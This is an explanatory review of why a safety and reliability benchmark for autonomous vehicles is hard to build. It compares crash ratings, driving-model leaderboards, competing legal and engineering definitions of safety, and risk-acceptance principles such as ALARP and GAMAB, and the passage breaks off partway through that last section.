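# Defining and verifying sufficient dependability for autonomous vehicles: why a safety and reliability benchmark is hard to build

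## What a safety benchmark for autonomous vehicles would need

An autonomous vehicle has an automated driving system that does the whole driving task within set conditions, without needing a human driver. A safety benchmark would be an agreed test or number for judging whether such a vehicle is safe enough for public roads. No such benchmark is generally accepted. Researchers, car makers and regulators have plenty of measurements, but they disagree about which one would show that a vehicle is safe enough and what value it would have to reach.

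The usual vocabulary comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard that defines six levels of driving automation. At Level 0 a person does all the driving. At Levels 1 and 2 the system steers, controls the speed or does both, while a human driver supervises. A Level 3 system does all the driving, but a person must be ready to take over on request. A Level 4 system can also stop the car when something breaks or conditions change, so nobody on board has to be able to drive. It works only within certain limits, which a Level 5 system would not have. Autonomous vehicles in the sense used here are Level 4, although SAE International advises against the term "autonomous".

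SAE International's levels describe how a car's designers intended to divide the driving between the driver and the system. They set no performance requirements, so a Level 4 car can drive badly.

A Level 4 system's operational design domain is the set of roads, areas, speeds, weather and hours its designers built it for. One of SAE International's examples is a vehicle that drives only on a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. Safety evidence holds for the domain where it was gathered. A spotless record on that base would be weak evidence of safety in a city at night, and when a company adds freeways or snow to the domain, some of its old evidence no longer applies.

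### Dependability, and the car that stops

The concept of dependability comes from computer engineering. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives two definitions. The original defines dependability as the ability to deliver service "that can justifiably be trusted". The alternative defines it as the ability to avoid failures "more frequent and more severe than is acceptable". The second is meant as a criterion for deciding whether a system is dependable, but it doesn't specify what frequency of failure is acceptable.

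Dependability has several attributes. Availability is readiness for correct service, and reliability is the continuity of that service. Safety is the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and their surroundings. Integrity is the absence of improper alterations to the system, and maintainability is how easily people can repair and modify it.

Safety engineers use a few more words in a narrow sense. Harm is injury to people or damage to property. A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, such as a car standing in a fast lane after dark. Risk combines the likelihood of harm with its severity. A failure rate is the expected number of unwanted events of a given kind per mile or per hour. For example, a fleet with 12 injury crashes in 10 million miles has an estimated rate of 1.2 per million miles. The kind of event has to be specified because the same fleet has different failure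 rates for deaths, injury crashes and rides that end early.

A car that stops in its lane whenever its software has low confidence may hardly ever hit anything, but it is unreliable as a taxi because it keeps interrupting rides, and it endangers the people behind it. If, to use invented numbers, it stops once every 1,000 miles and another vehicle runs into it on one stop in 10,000, the stops lead to one crash per 10 million miles. A count of only the crashes that the autonomous vehicle caused might omit all of them.

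Such a stop can be by design. SAE International uses the term "minimal risk condition" for the stable, stopped state that a Level 4 car reaches after a failure, and stopping in the car's current path of travel can qualify. The definition of failure used by Avižienis and colleagues can still cover such a stop, because a service fails if it departs from its specification or if the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for. They give availability and safety as an example of conflicting attributes that designers have to trade off. At the extreme, a car that never left the depot would have no crashes but would carry no passengers.

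How long a car stays stopped may depend on a remote assistant. In another of SAE International's examples, a car stops for an object in its lane, the assistant sees through the cameras that it is an empty bag, and the car drives on. A test of the car alone would miss delays caused by an understaffed control room. For similar reasons, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020) argue in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* that engineers should first set dependability requirements for the whole mobility service, then assign them to the vehicle, the roadside sensors and the cloud systems.

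### The parts of a benchmark

Computer engineers were working on dependability benchmarks before autonomous vehicles needed one. *A Dependability Benchmark for OLTP Application Environments* (Vieira and Madeira, 2003) presents one for database systems that process business transactions. Vieira and Madeira first ran a standard load of simulated orders and payments on a system without faults. They then repeated the run many times, injecting one fault each time, and recorded how many transactions per minute the system completed, how many data errors appeared and how much of the time the system responded to users.

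Two of their remarks also apply to cars. First, a benchmark differs from other kinds of testing because industry and users agree that it is representative enough to be useful, so a research group can propose one but cannot establish it. Second, their results were relative. An engineer could use them to compare two databases but not to predict how either would perform in the field, and a vehicle regulator wants that prediction. Agreement was slow even for computers. *Dependability Benchmarking of Computing Systems* (2005), by the organisers of a DSN conference panel, noted that no dependability benchmark had wide acceptance.

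(The word has another use in this area. Roohi, Kaur and colleagues (2018), in *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark*, posed five mathematical problems about cars that follow a simple safety policy on a straight road. Their benchmark was a challenge to the makers of automatic proof software, and they found that nine existing tools could not even express the problems.)

A complete safety benchmark for an autonomous vehicle might read like this invented example, in which every phrase reflects a decision: *Within its operational design domain, the vehicle has at most half as many injury crashes per mile as human drivers on the same roads. An independent body shows this with 95 percent confidence from miles driven without a human driver. The licensing authority requires this evidence before granting a permit.*

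"Injury crashes" specifies what to count. Deaths matter most but are rare, while minor scrapes are common and may have little to do with deaths. "At most half" is the threshold, or acceptance criterion, which is the level of risk the vehicle must not exceed. Someone else could choose "no more than" or "a tenth of", and no measurement of the vehicle can show which is right. "Human drivers on the same roads" is the comparison group, but the phrase doesn't specify whether to include drunk or exhausted drivers.

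The procedure covers who collects the miles, with which version of the software, and who decides whether a bump was a crash. The benchmark needs statistical confidence because crashes are partly a matter of luck. A car with no crashes in its first thousand miles has shown almost nothing, since most human drivers could do the same. Some body also has to adopt the result and act on it. If any of these parts is missing or inadequate, the others can be useless. A regulator can't use even a precise crash rate to make a decision without a threshold, and can't apply a threshold without a workable procedure.

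### Crash ratings for new cars

Buyers of ordinary cars already have something like a benchmark in the star ratings published by Euro NCAP, a European organisation that tests new models. Under its *Overall Assessment Protocol* (2026), a car can earn 100 points in each of four stages: safe driving, crash avoidance, crash protection and post-crash safety. Five stars require 80 percent in every stage, and at most five points can be transferred between neighbouring stages, so strong crash protection can make up for only a small shortfall in crash avoidance. To give manufacturers time, Euro NCAP set lower thresholds for safe driving in 2026 and 2027 and for crash avoidance in 2026. Euro NCAP (2025) has announced that it will revise the tests every three years.

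The Euro NCAP scheme has measures, a threshold, a written procedure and an organisation that backs it, but it doesn't include a crash rate. It awards points for particular features in situations chosen beforehand, such as a frontal impact or a pedestrian in the car's path. Robotaxis have no human driver, but 70 of the 100 points in the safe driving stage concern equipment for one, including 25 for driver monitoring and 20 for speed assistance.

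Crash ratings reasonably leave out the driver's skill because licensing authorities test drivers separately, but in an autonomous vehicle the driver is part of the product. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, judge the rating programmes inadequate for Level 4 and 5 vehicles for this reason, and report that no systematic programme of third-party testing exists for them. They propose a programme of their own, so they have some interest in identifying this gap. They also cite a study in which over 90 percent of crashes involving autonomous vehicles happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. If that holds generally, a rating scheme that only added a few dramatic emergencies would still not test the conditions in which most crashes happen.

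### Leaderboards for driving models

Researchers use public leaderboards to rank driving models, the neural networks that turn camera images into a planned path. Much of this evaluation is open-loop, meaning that the model proposes a path for a recorded situation, but the path doesn't affect what happens next in the recording. The survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that such a test cannot show whether errors accumulate or whether the model can recover from them. In a closed-loop test, a simulator carries out each plan, so the model has to plan again from the position its last plan led to.

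The leading open-loop benchmark, NAVSIM, scores a four-second plan with this formula:

$$\text{PDMS} = NC \times DAC \times \frac{5\,TTC + 2\,C + 5\,EP}{12}$$

NC measures whether the plan avoids at-fault collisions, and DAC measures whether it stays on the drivable area. A violation of either can reduce the whole score to zero. TTC rewards a margin of time before any collision, C rewards comfort, and EP rewards progress along the route. A plan that earns 0.8 on progress and full marks on everything else scores 11/12, or about 92 percent.

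In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected published results for eight models tested on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark of 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator. The models' rankings on the two benchmarks agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means the same order. An older open-loop measure, the distance between the planned path and the human driver's path, did not correlate significantly with closed-loop results in a set of seven models.

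On its own, the collision component, which sounds most like a measure of safety, was a weak guide to the closed-loop score. Its rank correlation with that score was only 0.45, against 0.83 for progress. SafeDrive, the model with the best collision score, came third on NAVSIM and fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute its fall to penalties for slow driving, but they also say the scoring protocol behind these figures keeps speed out of the main score, so the cause remains unclear. The comparison covers only eight models, and their collision scores all lie between 97.8 and 99.5 percent, a range too narrow to rank them well.

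Bench2Drive calculates its closed-loop score by multiplying the share of the route that the car completes by a penalty for each offence: 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for hitting a vehicle and 0.70 for running a red light. The score is therefore not a crash rate. A car that hits one pedestrian and then finishes the route scores 50 percent. The best of the eight models averaged 89 percent and completed 70 percent of the routes without an offence.

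*LaWanle* (Gao, Gao et al., 2026) tests a single skill, turning at a junction. The researchers drew 269 turns from three closed-loop simulators whose scenes come from recordings of real roads, and ran six released driving models through them. The four models with NAVSIM scores planned between 86 and 95 percent of turns successfully there under a strict rule. In closed loop, under a more lenient rule, the six models passed 36 percent of turns on average, and the best result for any model on any simulator was 68 percent. Small errors of direction inside the junction caused many of the failures. When the researchers rotated the car 4 degrees to one side at the junction entry, models failed between a fifth and a third of the turns they had otherwise passed, though the side that caused these failures differed from model to model.

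The simulators also disagreed with each other. One model, WA-JEPA, passed 68 percent of the turns on one simulator and 9 percent on another. A replay of the recorded human drive failed about one turn in nine on two of the three simulators, far more than any real driver would, so some of the failures must come from the simulators and their scoring. Because these are research models, their results are evidence about leaderboards but not about the software in commercial robotaxis. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) treats NAVSIM scores as proxy evidence and notes that Bench2Drive scores depend on the mix of situations in CARLA.

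That mix is the deeper difficulty, and a perfect simulator would not remove it. Liu and colleagues write the quantity that matters as

$$P(A) = \mathbb{E}\big[P(A \mid x)\big], \quad x \sim P(x)$$

where A is a crash and x is a traffic situation that turns up as often as it does in real traffic. Take a car that crashes in one of every ten aggressive cut-ins and never otherwise. If it meets such a cut-in once every 100,000 miles, it crashes once per million miles. In a test suite where half the runs are cut-ins, it fails 5 percent of the runs. Move the car to a city with ten times as many cut-ins and its crash rate rises tenfold, while its score in the suite stays where it was. The designers of a test choose their own mix, often a harsh one: on HUGSIM, one of the simulators that Gao and colleagues used, a vehicle steers deliberately at the car in a quarter of all scenarios. Without knowing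 how often each situation occurs on the road, nobody can convert the score into crashes per mile.

### Driverless service in late 2026, and the order of the questions

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had opened its driverless service to the public in 14 American cities by September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In October it added nearly 250 square miles across five areas (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). Baidu's Apollo Go operates in Wuhan and other Chinese cities.

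The parts of a benchmark depend on one another, so they have a natural order. The definition of safety comes first because it determines what to count. The next steps are to set the acceptable level of risk and choose which human drivers to use for comparison. A statistician can then calculate how many miles are needed to demonstrate safety. Because that number is large, people must also decide how to combine road miles with earlier evidence when the software keeps changing, and how much weight to give scenario tests, simulation and near misses. The remaining topics are the road record of driverless fleets so far and how regulators and standards bodies make decisions without a benchmark.

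## Competing definitions of safety

Engineers, ethicists, companies and regulators define the safety of an autonomous vehicle in at least six ways. A car that often drives into people is unsafe under all six. The definitions differ on whether a car is unsafe when another driver hits it, or when it causes harm without touching anyone. A benchmark based on one definition would therefore count events that a benchmark based on another would leave out.

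### Absence of unreasonable risk

The car industry usually takes its definition of safety from ISO 26262, a 2018 international standard on malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. The standard defines safety as the "absence of unreasonable risk". *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) traces the definitions behind that phrase. A risk is unreasonable if people judge it unacceptable in its context "according to valid societal moral concepts". Risk has its usual engineering meaning, but harm covers only physical injury to people, and a hazard must come from a malfunction, meaning that the system fails or behaves in a way its designers did not intend.

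A car can work exactly as designed and still drive badly because its designers overlooked something. ISO 21448 (2022) covers this case by applying the same definition of safety to hazards from "functional insufficiencies". These include gaps in the specification, such as a missing instruction for flooded roads, and technical limits, such as the range of a sensor.

The definition includes the word "unreasonable" because no complex machine is free of risk. Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* that extreme caution would reduce mobility, so engineers have to balance the two. But the word makes the definition hard to apply. In *Managing Inherent Risk*, Braun, Brettin and colleagues (2026) describe a "translation gap" between society's moral concepts and criteria that engineers can use.

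Engineers also tend to apply the definition to one hazard at a time. According to Koopman and Widen, companies list the hazards, analyse each one and reduce its risk until it is no longer unreasonable. ISO 26262 doesn't explicitly require them to add up the remaining risks. Suppose a car has 1,000 unrelated hazards, each killing one person per billion miles. An engineer might accept any one of them, but together they kill one person per million miles, which is far worse than human driving. UL 4600, an American standard written for autonomous vehicles, strongly recommends adding the risks together, and it includes damage to property, animals and the environment as well as injuries. However, it lets whoever writes the safety case, the structured argument that the vehicle is acceptably safe, define "acceptable".

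A car can also drive poorly without having any particular defect. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman imagines a city where every car drives as well as an average 18-year-old with a licence. Regulators looking for a specific fault would find nothing to recall, but the roads could become more dangerous because most of today's drivers are older and safer.

### Positive risk balance

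A definition based on total harm would catch the 18-year-old drivers. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), which the German transport minister appointed, concluded that the state may license automated driving only if it promises "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving". The Commission called this "a positive balance of risks", now usually known among engineers as positive risk balance. Koopman uses a slightly weaker version, which requires only that the vehicles be no worse than human drivers.

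The Commission accepted that some crashes are technically unavoidable, but held that this is no reason to keep automated driving off the roads if its benefits clearly outweigh its harms. The argument is that if automated vehicles kill fewer people than the drivers they replace, waiting for perfect vehicles would lead to more deaths.

The Commission made a positive risk balance necessary but not sufficient for a licence. Its other rules require cars to drive defensively, pose as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users, and never sacrifice people who had no part in creating the risk. Koopman and Widen observe that industry discussions usually mention only the risk balance.

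The balance alone doesn't show who gets hurt. Koopman and Widen imagine a system that halves total road deaths while doubling pedestrian deaths. The United States has about 40,000 road deaths a year, and 7,522 pedestrians died in 2022. On those figures, total deaths would fall to about 20,000, but pedestrian deaths would rise to about 15,000, from under a fifth of the total to about three quarters.

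Risk can shift in this way without anyone intending it. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) points out that recent methods for planning a car's movements minimise risk only from the car's own perspective, and argues that this may increase the risk to others. A car might, for example, pass close to a cyclist to stay farther from an oncoming lorry. Some ethicists want more than a ban on such shifts. One recommendation from a European Commission expert group, summarised in Mladenović (2021), is to redress existing inequalities in vulnerability among road users. A fleet that cut every group's deaths by the same percentage would satisfy a ban on shifting risk but might not redress those inequalities.

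### Formal driving rules

Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving technology, proposed a definition of safety that does not involve a crash rate. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) noted that a car surrounded by others on a motorway cannot guarantee that none of them will hit it. They argued that a reasonable aim is for the car never to be part of the cause of an accident and to compensate for other drivers' reasonable mistakes.

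The Responsibility-Sensitive Safety model turns the legal duty of care into five rules. A car must not hit another from behind or cut in recklessly. It must not insist on its right of way, and it must take care where visibility is limited. The fifth rule is "If you can avoid an accident without causing another one, you must do it."

Each rule has a mathematical form. For one car following another, the smallest safe gap is

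$$d_{\min} = \left[v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r+\rho a)^2}{2b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}\right]_+$$

where the rear car travels at speed $v_r$ and the front car at $v_f$. The formula describes a worst case. The front car brakes as hard as $b_f$. The rear car takes time $\rho$ to respond, may accelerate at up to $a$ in the meantime, and then brakes at no less than $b_r$. The first three terms are the distance that the rear car covers before it stops, and the last is the distance that the front car covers. The plus sign means that a negative result counts as zero.

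In an invented example, one car follows another, both at 20 metres per second (45 miles per hour). The rear car takes half a second to respond, accelerating at 2 metres per second squared during that time, and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared while the front car brakes at 8. The safe gap is about 40 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that cars will not collide if they all keep to such limits and respond properly when a gap becomes unsafe.

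The proof depends on the values chosen. If the front car in the example can actually brake at 10 metres per second squared, the gap should have been 45 metres. A designer who allows for arbitrarily hard braking needs 65 metres, and treats every car ahead as if it were standing still. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues leave the choice to regulators because it trades safety against the flow of traffic. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), an outside analysis of the model, similarly calls its notions of assertive and aggressive driving "fundamentally *social*" because they depend on what a particular society accepts. Nobody can calculate a crash rate from the rules alone, because it also depends on the car's sensors and on how often other drivers break the model's assumptions.

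### The careful and competent driver

Lawmakers have preferred a comparison with a good human driver. Nolte and colleagues report that, under the United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, official safety principles must make authorised vehicles' safety "equivalent to, or higher than, that of careful and competent human drivers". The United Nations' January draft was similar, calling for performance "at least at the level of a competent and careful human driver" as well as freedom from unreasonable safety risk, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026). Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* describes the same standard in the two texts the UN forum has since adopted.

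The careful and competent driver is a familiar standard in law. It is stricter than a comparison with all drivers, because some of them are drunk or half asleep. But it is a standard of conduct, so there are no crash data for such a driver.

It is also unclear whether the comparison applies overall or in each situation. An autonomous vehicle could be safer overall than careful drivers but regularly hit stationary lorries that any careful driver would see. An earlier rule, UN Regulation No. 157, supports both readings. It defines a risk as unreasonable if the "overall level of risk" is higher than with a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle, but it also refers to reasonably foreseeable and preventable collisions, which suggests judging each collision separately. Nolte and colleagues add that the regulation does not tie the comparison to the vehicle's operational design domain, so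 it does not specify which roads the human driver should be assessed on.

### Behavioural safety

Liu and colleagues propose a programme of third-party tests and define behavioural safety for it as the "absence of unreasonable risk" from hazards that a vehicle creates through "unsafe behavioral responses to and interaction with the traffic environment". Behavioural safety concerns the decisions of a vehicle whose hardware and software are working properly.

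When another car cuts in, braking too late is an unsafe response. Interaction covers what happens before and after the cut-in. A vehicle that lingers in another driver's blind spot makes a cut-in more likely, and one that brakes very hard may cause the car behind to hit it. A test that only checked whether the vehicle avoided the car in front would miss both problems.

Liu and colleagues argue that ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 do not address this kind of interaction. But Koopman and Widen include driving behaviour in the scope of ISO 21448, and Nolte and colleagues note that Waymo already uses the term "behavioral safety" for the problems that ISO 21448 covers. The proposal therefore looks more like a change of emphasis, from how engineers develop a car to how it behaves in traffic. It also keeps the word "unreasonable", with the difficulties described above. And it leaves out equipment failures,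 so defects such as bad brakes would need a separate assessment.

### Safety as a set of constraints

Koopman and Widen, an engineer and a law professor, think the basic terms need replacing. Their examples come mostly from American robotaxis in 2023. Firefighters and other emergency workers in San Francisco had reported dozens of cases of robotaxis getting in their way. Vehicles had driven into closed roads and emergency scenes, and groups of them had stalled in the street. Many of these incidents injured nobody, and standard definitions, which centre on crashes and malfunctions, don't describe them well.

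Under their definitions, a system is acceptable if it "meets all safety constraints as shown by a safety case". A safety constraint is "a limitation imposed on risk or other aspects of the system by stakeholder requirements". Risk combines the probability of a loss, or of a pattern of losses, with the importance of the consequences to the people affected. Loss includes "negative societal externalities", meaning costs that fall on the rest of society, and a loss counts regardless of who is to blame. They advise against using "safe" alone and prefer "acceptably safe".

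Nolte and colleagues doubt that the new definitions are necessary and think the new term "loss" mainly moves the complexity elsewhere. General standards already define risk broadly, for example as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", and engineers could widen the definition of harm to include violations of values such as mobility or legality. Koopman and Widen, who had anticipated such a proposal, argue that a company looking for cheap compliance will read the old terms as narrowly as it can, so the standard itself has to state the wider meaning.

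In his 2026 essay Koopman turns the approach into a list of conditions, all of which a fleet must meet:

- It causes no more harm overall than comparable human-driven vehicles.
- It avoids crashes about as well as a competent professional driver.
- It does not substantially raise the risk to any identifiable group of road users.
- It has no unresolved defect of the kind that leads to a recall.
- It obeys the rules of the road, except where a reasonable driver would depart from them.
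- It does nothing that could cost a human driver their licence.
- It conforms to the industry's safety and security standards.
- It does not make the transport system as a whole more dangerous, for instance by drawing passengers away from safer buses and trains.

The difference from a single score is easiest to see in symbols. Let $D_g$ be the number of deaths in group $g$, such as pedestrians or passengers. A benchmark based on one total accepts a fleet if

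$$\sum_g w_g D_g \le T$$

where $w_g$ is the weight given to a death in that group and $T$ is the limit. Under constraints, each group has a limit of its own:

$$D_g \le T_g \quad \text{for every } g$$

With equal weights, ten fewer passenger deaths outweigh nine more pedestrian deaths under the first formula, but not under the second if the extra nine put pedestrian deaths over their limit. Koopman compares constraints to air and water, because extra air does not help someone who has no water. He uses the economist Herbert Simon's term "satisficing" for accepting an option once it meets every threshold instead of searching for the best one. A fleet that meets every constraint can go into service even if it isn't perfect.

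Koopman's eight conditions leave eight thresholds without a number instead of one. Half of the conditions refer to human drivers or human-driven vehicles. He wants the affected groups to have a say in setting the limits, but he doesn't explain who would represent them or what happens if their demands conflict. A reader objected to the last condition in a reply under the essay, arguing that people could not otherwise have made some robotaxi trips, so the value of those trips has to be weighed against the added risk.

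### The school-crossing thought experiment

Koopman's main argument against judging safety by a single total of deaths is a hypothetical case in which all cars in the United States become autonomous overnight and road deaths fall from about 40,000 a year to 10,000. But every victim is a child on a marked crossing in a school zone, and every car that kills one is speeding and has just run a red light. Koopman expects news of the 10,000 dead schoolchildren to drown out news of the 30,000 lives saved, and he thinks it should.

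If only the total mattered, it would make no difference who the 10,000 were. Few people would agree, and that is enough to refute the claim that a lower total makes a fleet acceptably safe. The example can't show how much the total should matter, though, because it combines several wrongs. The victims are children, their risk has gone up, the cars are breaking the law, and the crashes are so alike that engineers could presumably find the cause. The main objection seems to be that the deaths are concentrated in one group. Most of the objection would remain if the cars obeyed every law and the same children died, but much of it would disappear if the 10,000 deaths were spread across the population as road deaths are today, so that every group's risk fell by three quarters.

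Defenders of positive risk balance can reply that nobody should have treated it as the only requirement. That is a fair defence of the Ethics Commission, whose other rules this fleet would break. A regulator would also recall a car that kept running red lights outside schools. But defenders who reply this way accept Koopman's point that positive risk balance is one condition among several.

A bolder defender would let the cars drive. Human driving leads to 40,000 deaths each year, including some children, and it is hard to justify 30,000 of those deaths to the victims as the way to keep deaths evenly spread. Giving extra weight to children does not easily change the result, since even if each child's death counted three times, the autonomous fleet's total would be 30,000, still below 40,000. Koopman rejects such weights because they let one group's concerns override another's.

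The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving considered programming a car to minimise the number of victims in an unavoidable crash, and compared this to compulsory vaccination, which also harms a few people whom nobody can identify beforehand. It thought such programming could be justified if it reduced every road user's risk "in equal measure", because it would then have been in the victims' interest too before anyone knew who they were. This reasoning suggests a test, which Koopman's fleet fails because it raises the risk to schoolchildren. A defender of the fleet could still reply that everyone is a child once, so in a stable population a baby born into the autonomous world would be about three quarters less likely to die on the road over a lifetime, although a death that did occur would come early.

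That answer does not work for another, less shocking example from Koopman. In it, affluent people ride in robotaxis with no risk of death, while the risk to poorer pedestrians triples and total deaths fall to just over half of today's number. Unlike childhood, poverty is not a stage of life that everyone goes through, so some people would bear the extra risk all their lives and never get the benefit.

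The best remaining defence is to require a positive balance for every group separately. This meets the objection but is hard to apply. With enough groups, some will look worse by chance, and deaths in a small group are so rare that a real increase could take years to detect. Koopman's limit on any "substantive increase" for an "identifiable" group does not define either adjective.

Constraints can also lead to deaths. If engineers can fix the fault at the school crossings, a short delay is easy to defend. If they can't, a strict constraint prevents 30,000 people a year from being saved. Koopman accepts some of this loss, writing in a note that public acceptance will start with fleets that save "potentially not-quite-as-many lives" but meet the other conditions.

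### A red light and a fire engine

Two ordinary incidents show how much the definitions differ. In the first, an autonomous vehicle approaches a junction on a green light, and a car coming from the side runs the red. The autonomous vehicle detects the car in time to stop but carries on, and the car hits it.

A lawyer would start by assigning blame for a crash, for example to a driver who ran a red light. Amnon Shashua, Mobileye's chief executive, defended this approach in Xconomy's *Mobileye Sets Safety-Based Rules of the Road for Self-Driving Tech* (2018). He argued that when a car without a human driver crashes, the companies that built it are liable, so they need a model that "clarifies the notion of blame". Companies have an obvious interest in such a model, though Mobileye's *Paving the Way Toward Safer Roads for All* denies that the system was designed to avoid liability.

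Koopman thinks that blame is the wrong measure of safety. If an autonomous vehicle is 49 percent responsible for a crash and a human 51 percent, blaming the human hides nearly half of the cause. He would instead ask whether the vehicle could reasonably have avoided the crash. This question also covers fault, since a vehicle that crashes through reckless driving could have avoided the crash by driving properly. A specialist interviewed for *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) similarly said that autonomous vehicles should detect red-light violations and brake in time.

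Judging whether a crash was avoidable requires a standard for how early the vehicle should have noticed the other car and how hard it should have braked. Koopman would also consider whether the vehicle had already slowed down because the situation looked risky, which is harder to judge from a recording than a late reaction.

When another driver fails to respond properly, the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety model of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues still requires the vehicle to take evasive action if a permitted manoeuvre would prevent the collision. Mobileye's *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* explains that the car may cross a lane line to do this, provided it causes no other collision. The model and behavioural safety could still differ on how the vehicle should stop. If a van is following too closely, under the model's mathematical rules the van is responsible for the gap and the vehicle may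 brake up to the assumed maximum. Liu and colleagues would also examine whether braking that hard caused a second crash.

In the second incident, an autonomous vehicle meets a situation it cannot handle and stops in its lane. A fire engine behind it can't get past for several minutes. If someone dies in the fire because of the delay, the death will not appear in any crash statistics, because there was no collision.

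The San Francisco fire department had counted 74 cases of robotaxi interference by August 2023, though none definitively showed that the interference had harmed anyone. Koopman's 2026 essay still lists blocked fire trucks among real incidents, along with vehicles that obstruct junctions during a power cut.

The designers may have intended the vehicle to stop, since regulations require a vehicle that can no longer drive to reach a minimal risk condition. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, stress that this condition is only the least risky one available at the time and may not be acceptable. They studied privately owned cars, but the same applies to a robotaxi stopped in front of a fire engine. They found no detailed requirements in European, German, Swiss or American rules for what should happen after the stop.

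The table shows the result of applying each definition to the two incidents. A single incident cannot make a fleet fail a definition based on a rate, so the entries for those definitions show how the incident would count.

| Definition | Hit by a car that ran a red light, with time to stop | Blocks a fire engine without a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Absence of unreasonable risk (ISO 26262, ISO 21448) | A hazard to investigate; unreasonable only if the remaining risk is too high | Usually not a hazard if the vehicle stopped as designed and injured nobody |
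| Positive risk balance | One more crash in the total, or none if only at-fault crashes count | Nothing in a total based on crashes |
| Responsibility-Sensitive Safety | Fails the fifth rule | Passes, because the rules concern collisions |
| Careful and competent driver | Fails if such a driver would have stopped | Fails if such a driver would have cleared the way |
| Behavioural safety | An unsafe response | Arguably an unsafe interaction, but a crash rate would miss it |
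| Koopman and Widen's constraints | Fails if defensive driving is a constraint | Fails if keeping clear of emergency vehicles is a constraint |

Reading the definitions more broadly could change some of these entries. For example, the Ethics Commission wrote of "harm", and a death caused by a delayed fire engine is harm. A regulator who adopted that reading would need records of delays and their consequences, which crash databases do not contain.

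### Unclear definitions in regulation

Nolte and colleagues found no explicit definition of safety or risk in the UN, EU, German and UK rules they examined. The UN and EU rules define only what makes a risk unreasonable. They call "safety" an open signifier, a word that different people use to mean different things, so a regulator and an engineer can agree that a car must be safe while disagreeing about what that requires.

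Nolte and colleagues found the worst problems in Germany. Parts of its regulation on autonomous vehicles forbid any danger to life and limb, which, read literally, would ban the vehicles altogether. Another part forbids only significant danger beyond the general risk of local traffic. An annex requires evidence that the vehicle is safer than human-driven ones. A vehicle exactly as safe as human drivers would meet the second requirement and fail the other two. The regulation also requires a stopped vehicle to be removed immediately if its minimal risk state endangers traffic. This would help a fire engine blocked by the vehicle, but they consider the rule contradictory because even a state of minimal risk involves some risk.

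They judged the British Act the most consistent, although it does not define safety either. It requires an "acceptably safe standard", and they read it as also treating inconvenience to the public as a kind of harm, which could cover a blocked road. They recommend that regulators remove the contradictions, consider harms other than injury, and encourage developers to record the reasons for their trade-offs.

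More recently, Braun and colleagues wrote that the lack of clarity in current regulation "remains an obstacle to successful market introduction". This is weak confirmation, because they cite a version of the same review and the two groups share several authors. The review is a close reading of legal texts. It shows that their wording is inconsistent, but it does not identify a vehicle whose approval was delayed or refused for that reason.

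## How much risk is acceptable

Engineers can't test a car against a phrase like "absence of unreasonable risk" until someone replaces it with a number. They usually start from a general principle for accepting risk, apply it to a benchmark such as the present rate of road deaths, and set an acceptance criterion. From the criterion they calculate a validation target, which is the amount of test evidence needed to show that the car meets it. People make value judgements at every stage, although the result looks like a calculation.

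### Principles borrowed from other industries

"As low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP, comes from British health and safety law. The Health and Safety Executive combines it with two limits. It normally treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 as intolerable for members of the public, and a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between the limits, whoever creates the risk must keep reducing it until the next improvement would cost grossly more than it is worth. Ordinary driving falls between them. The European Transport Safety Council's *A two-speed Europe on road safety* (2026) gives an EU average of 43 road deaths a year per million inhabitants, or about 1 in 23,000.

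ALARP therefore needs a list of possible improvements, with the cost and benefit of each. Suppose an extra sensor costs $2,000 per car, a company has 10,000 cars, and the sensor would prevent one death over their lifetime. The company would pay $20 million to save one life. If society values preventing a death at $10 million and "grossly more" means over three times as much, the company must fit the sensor. If "grossly more" means over one and a half times as much, the company can leave the sensor out. The decision depends on the value of a life and the size of the multiplier, and it can change as sensors get cheaper.

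GAMAB, short for the French *globalement au moins aussi bon*, requires a new system to be at least as good overall as the existing one. GAME is a close variant, with "equivalent" in place of "as good". The existing system's failure rate becomes the limit for the new one, so the calculation is trivial. Positive risk balance works much the same way, with human driving as the existing system.

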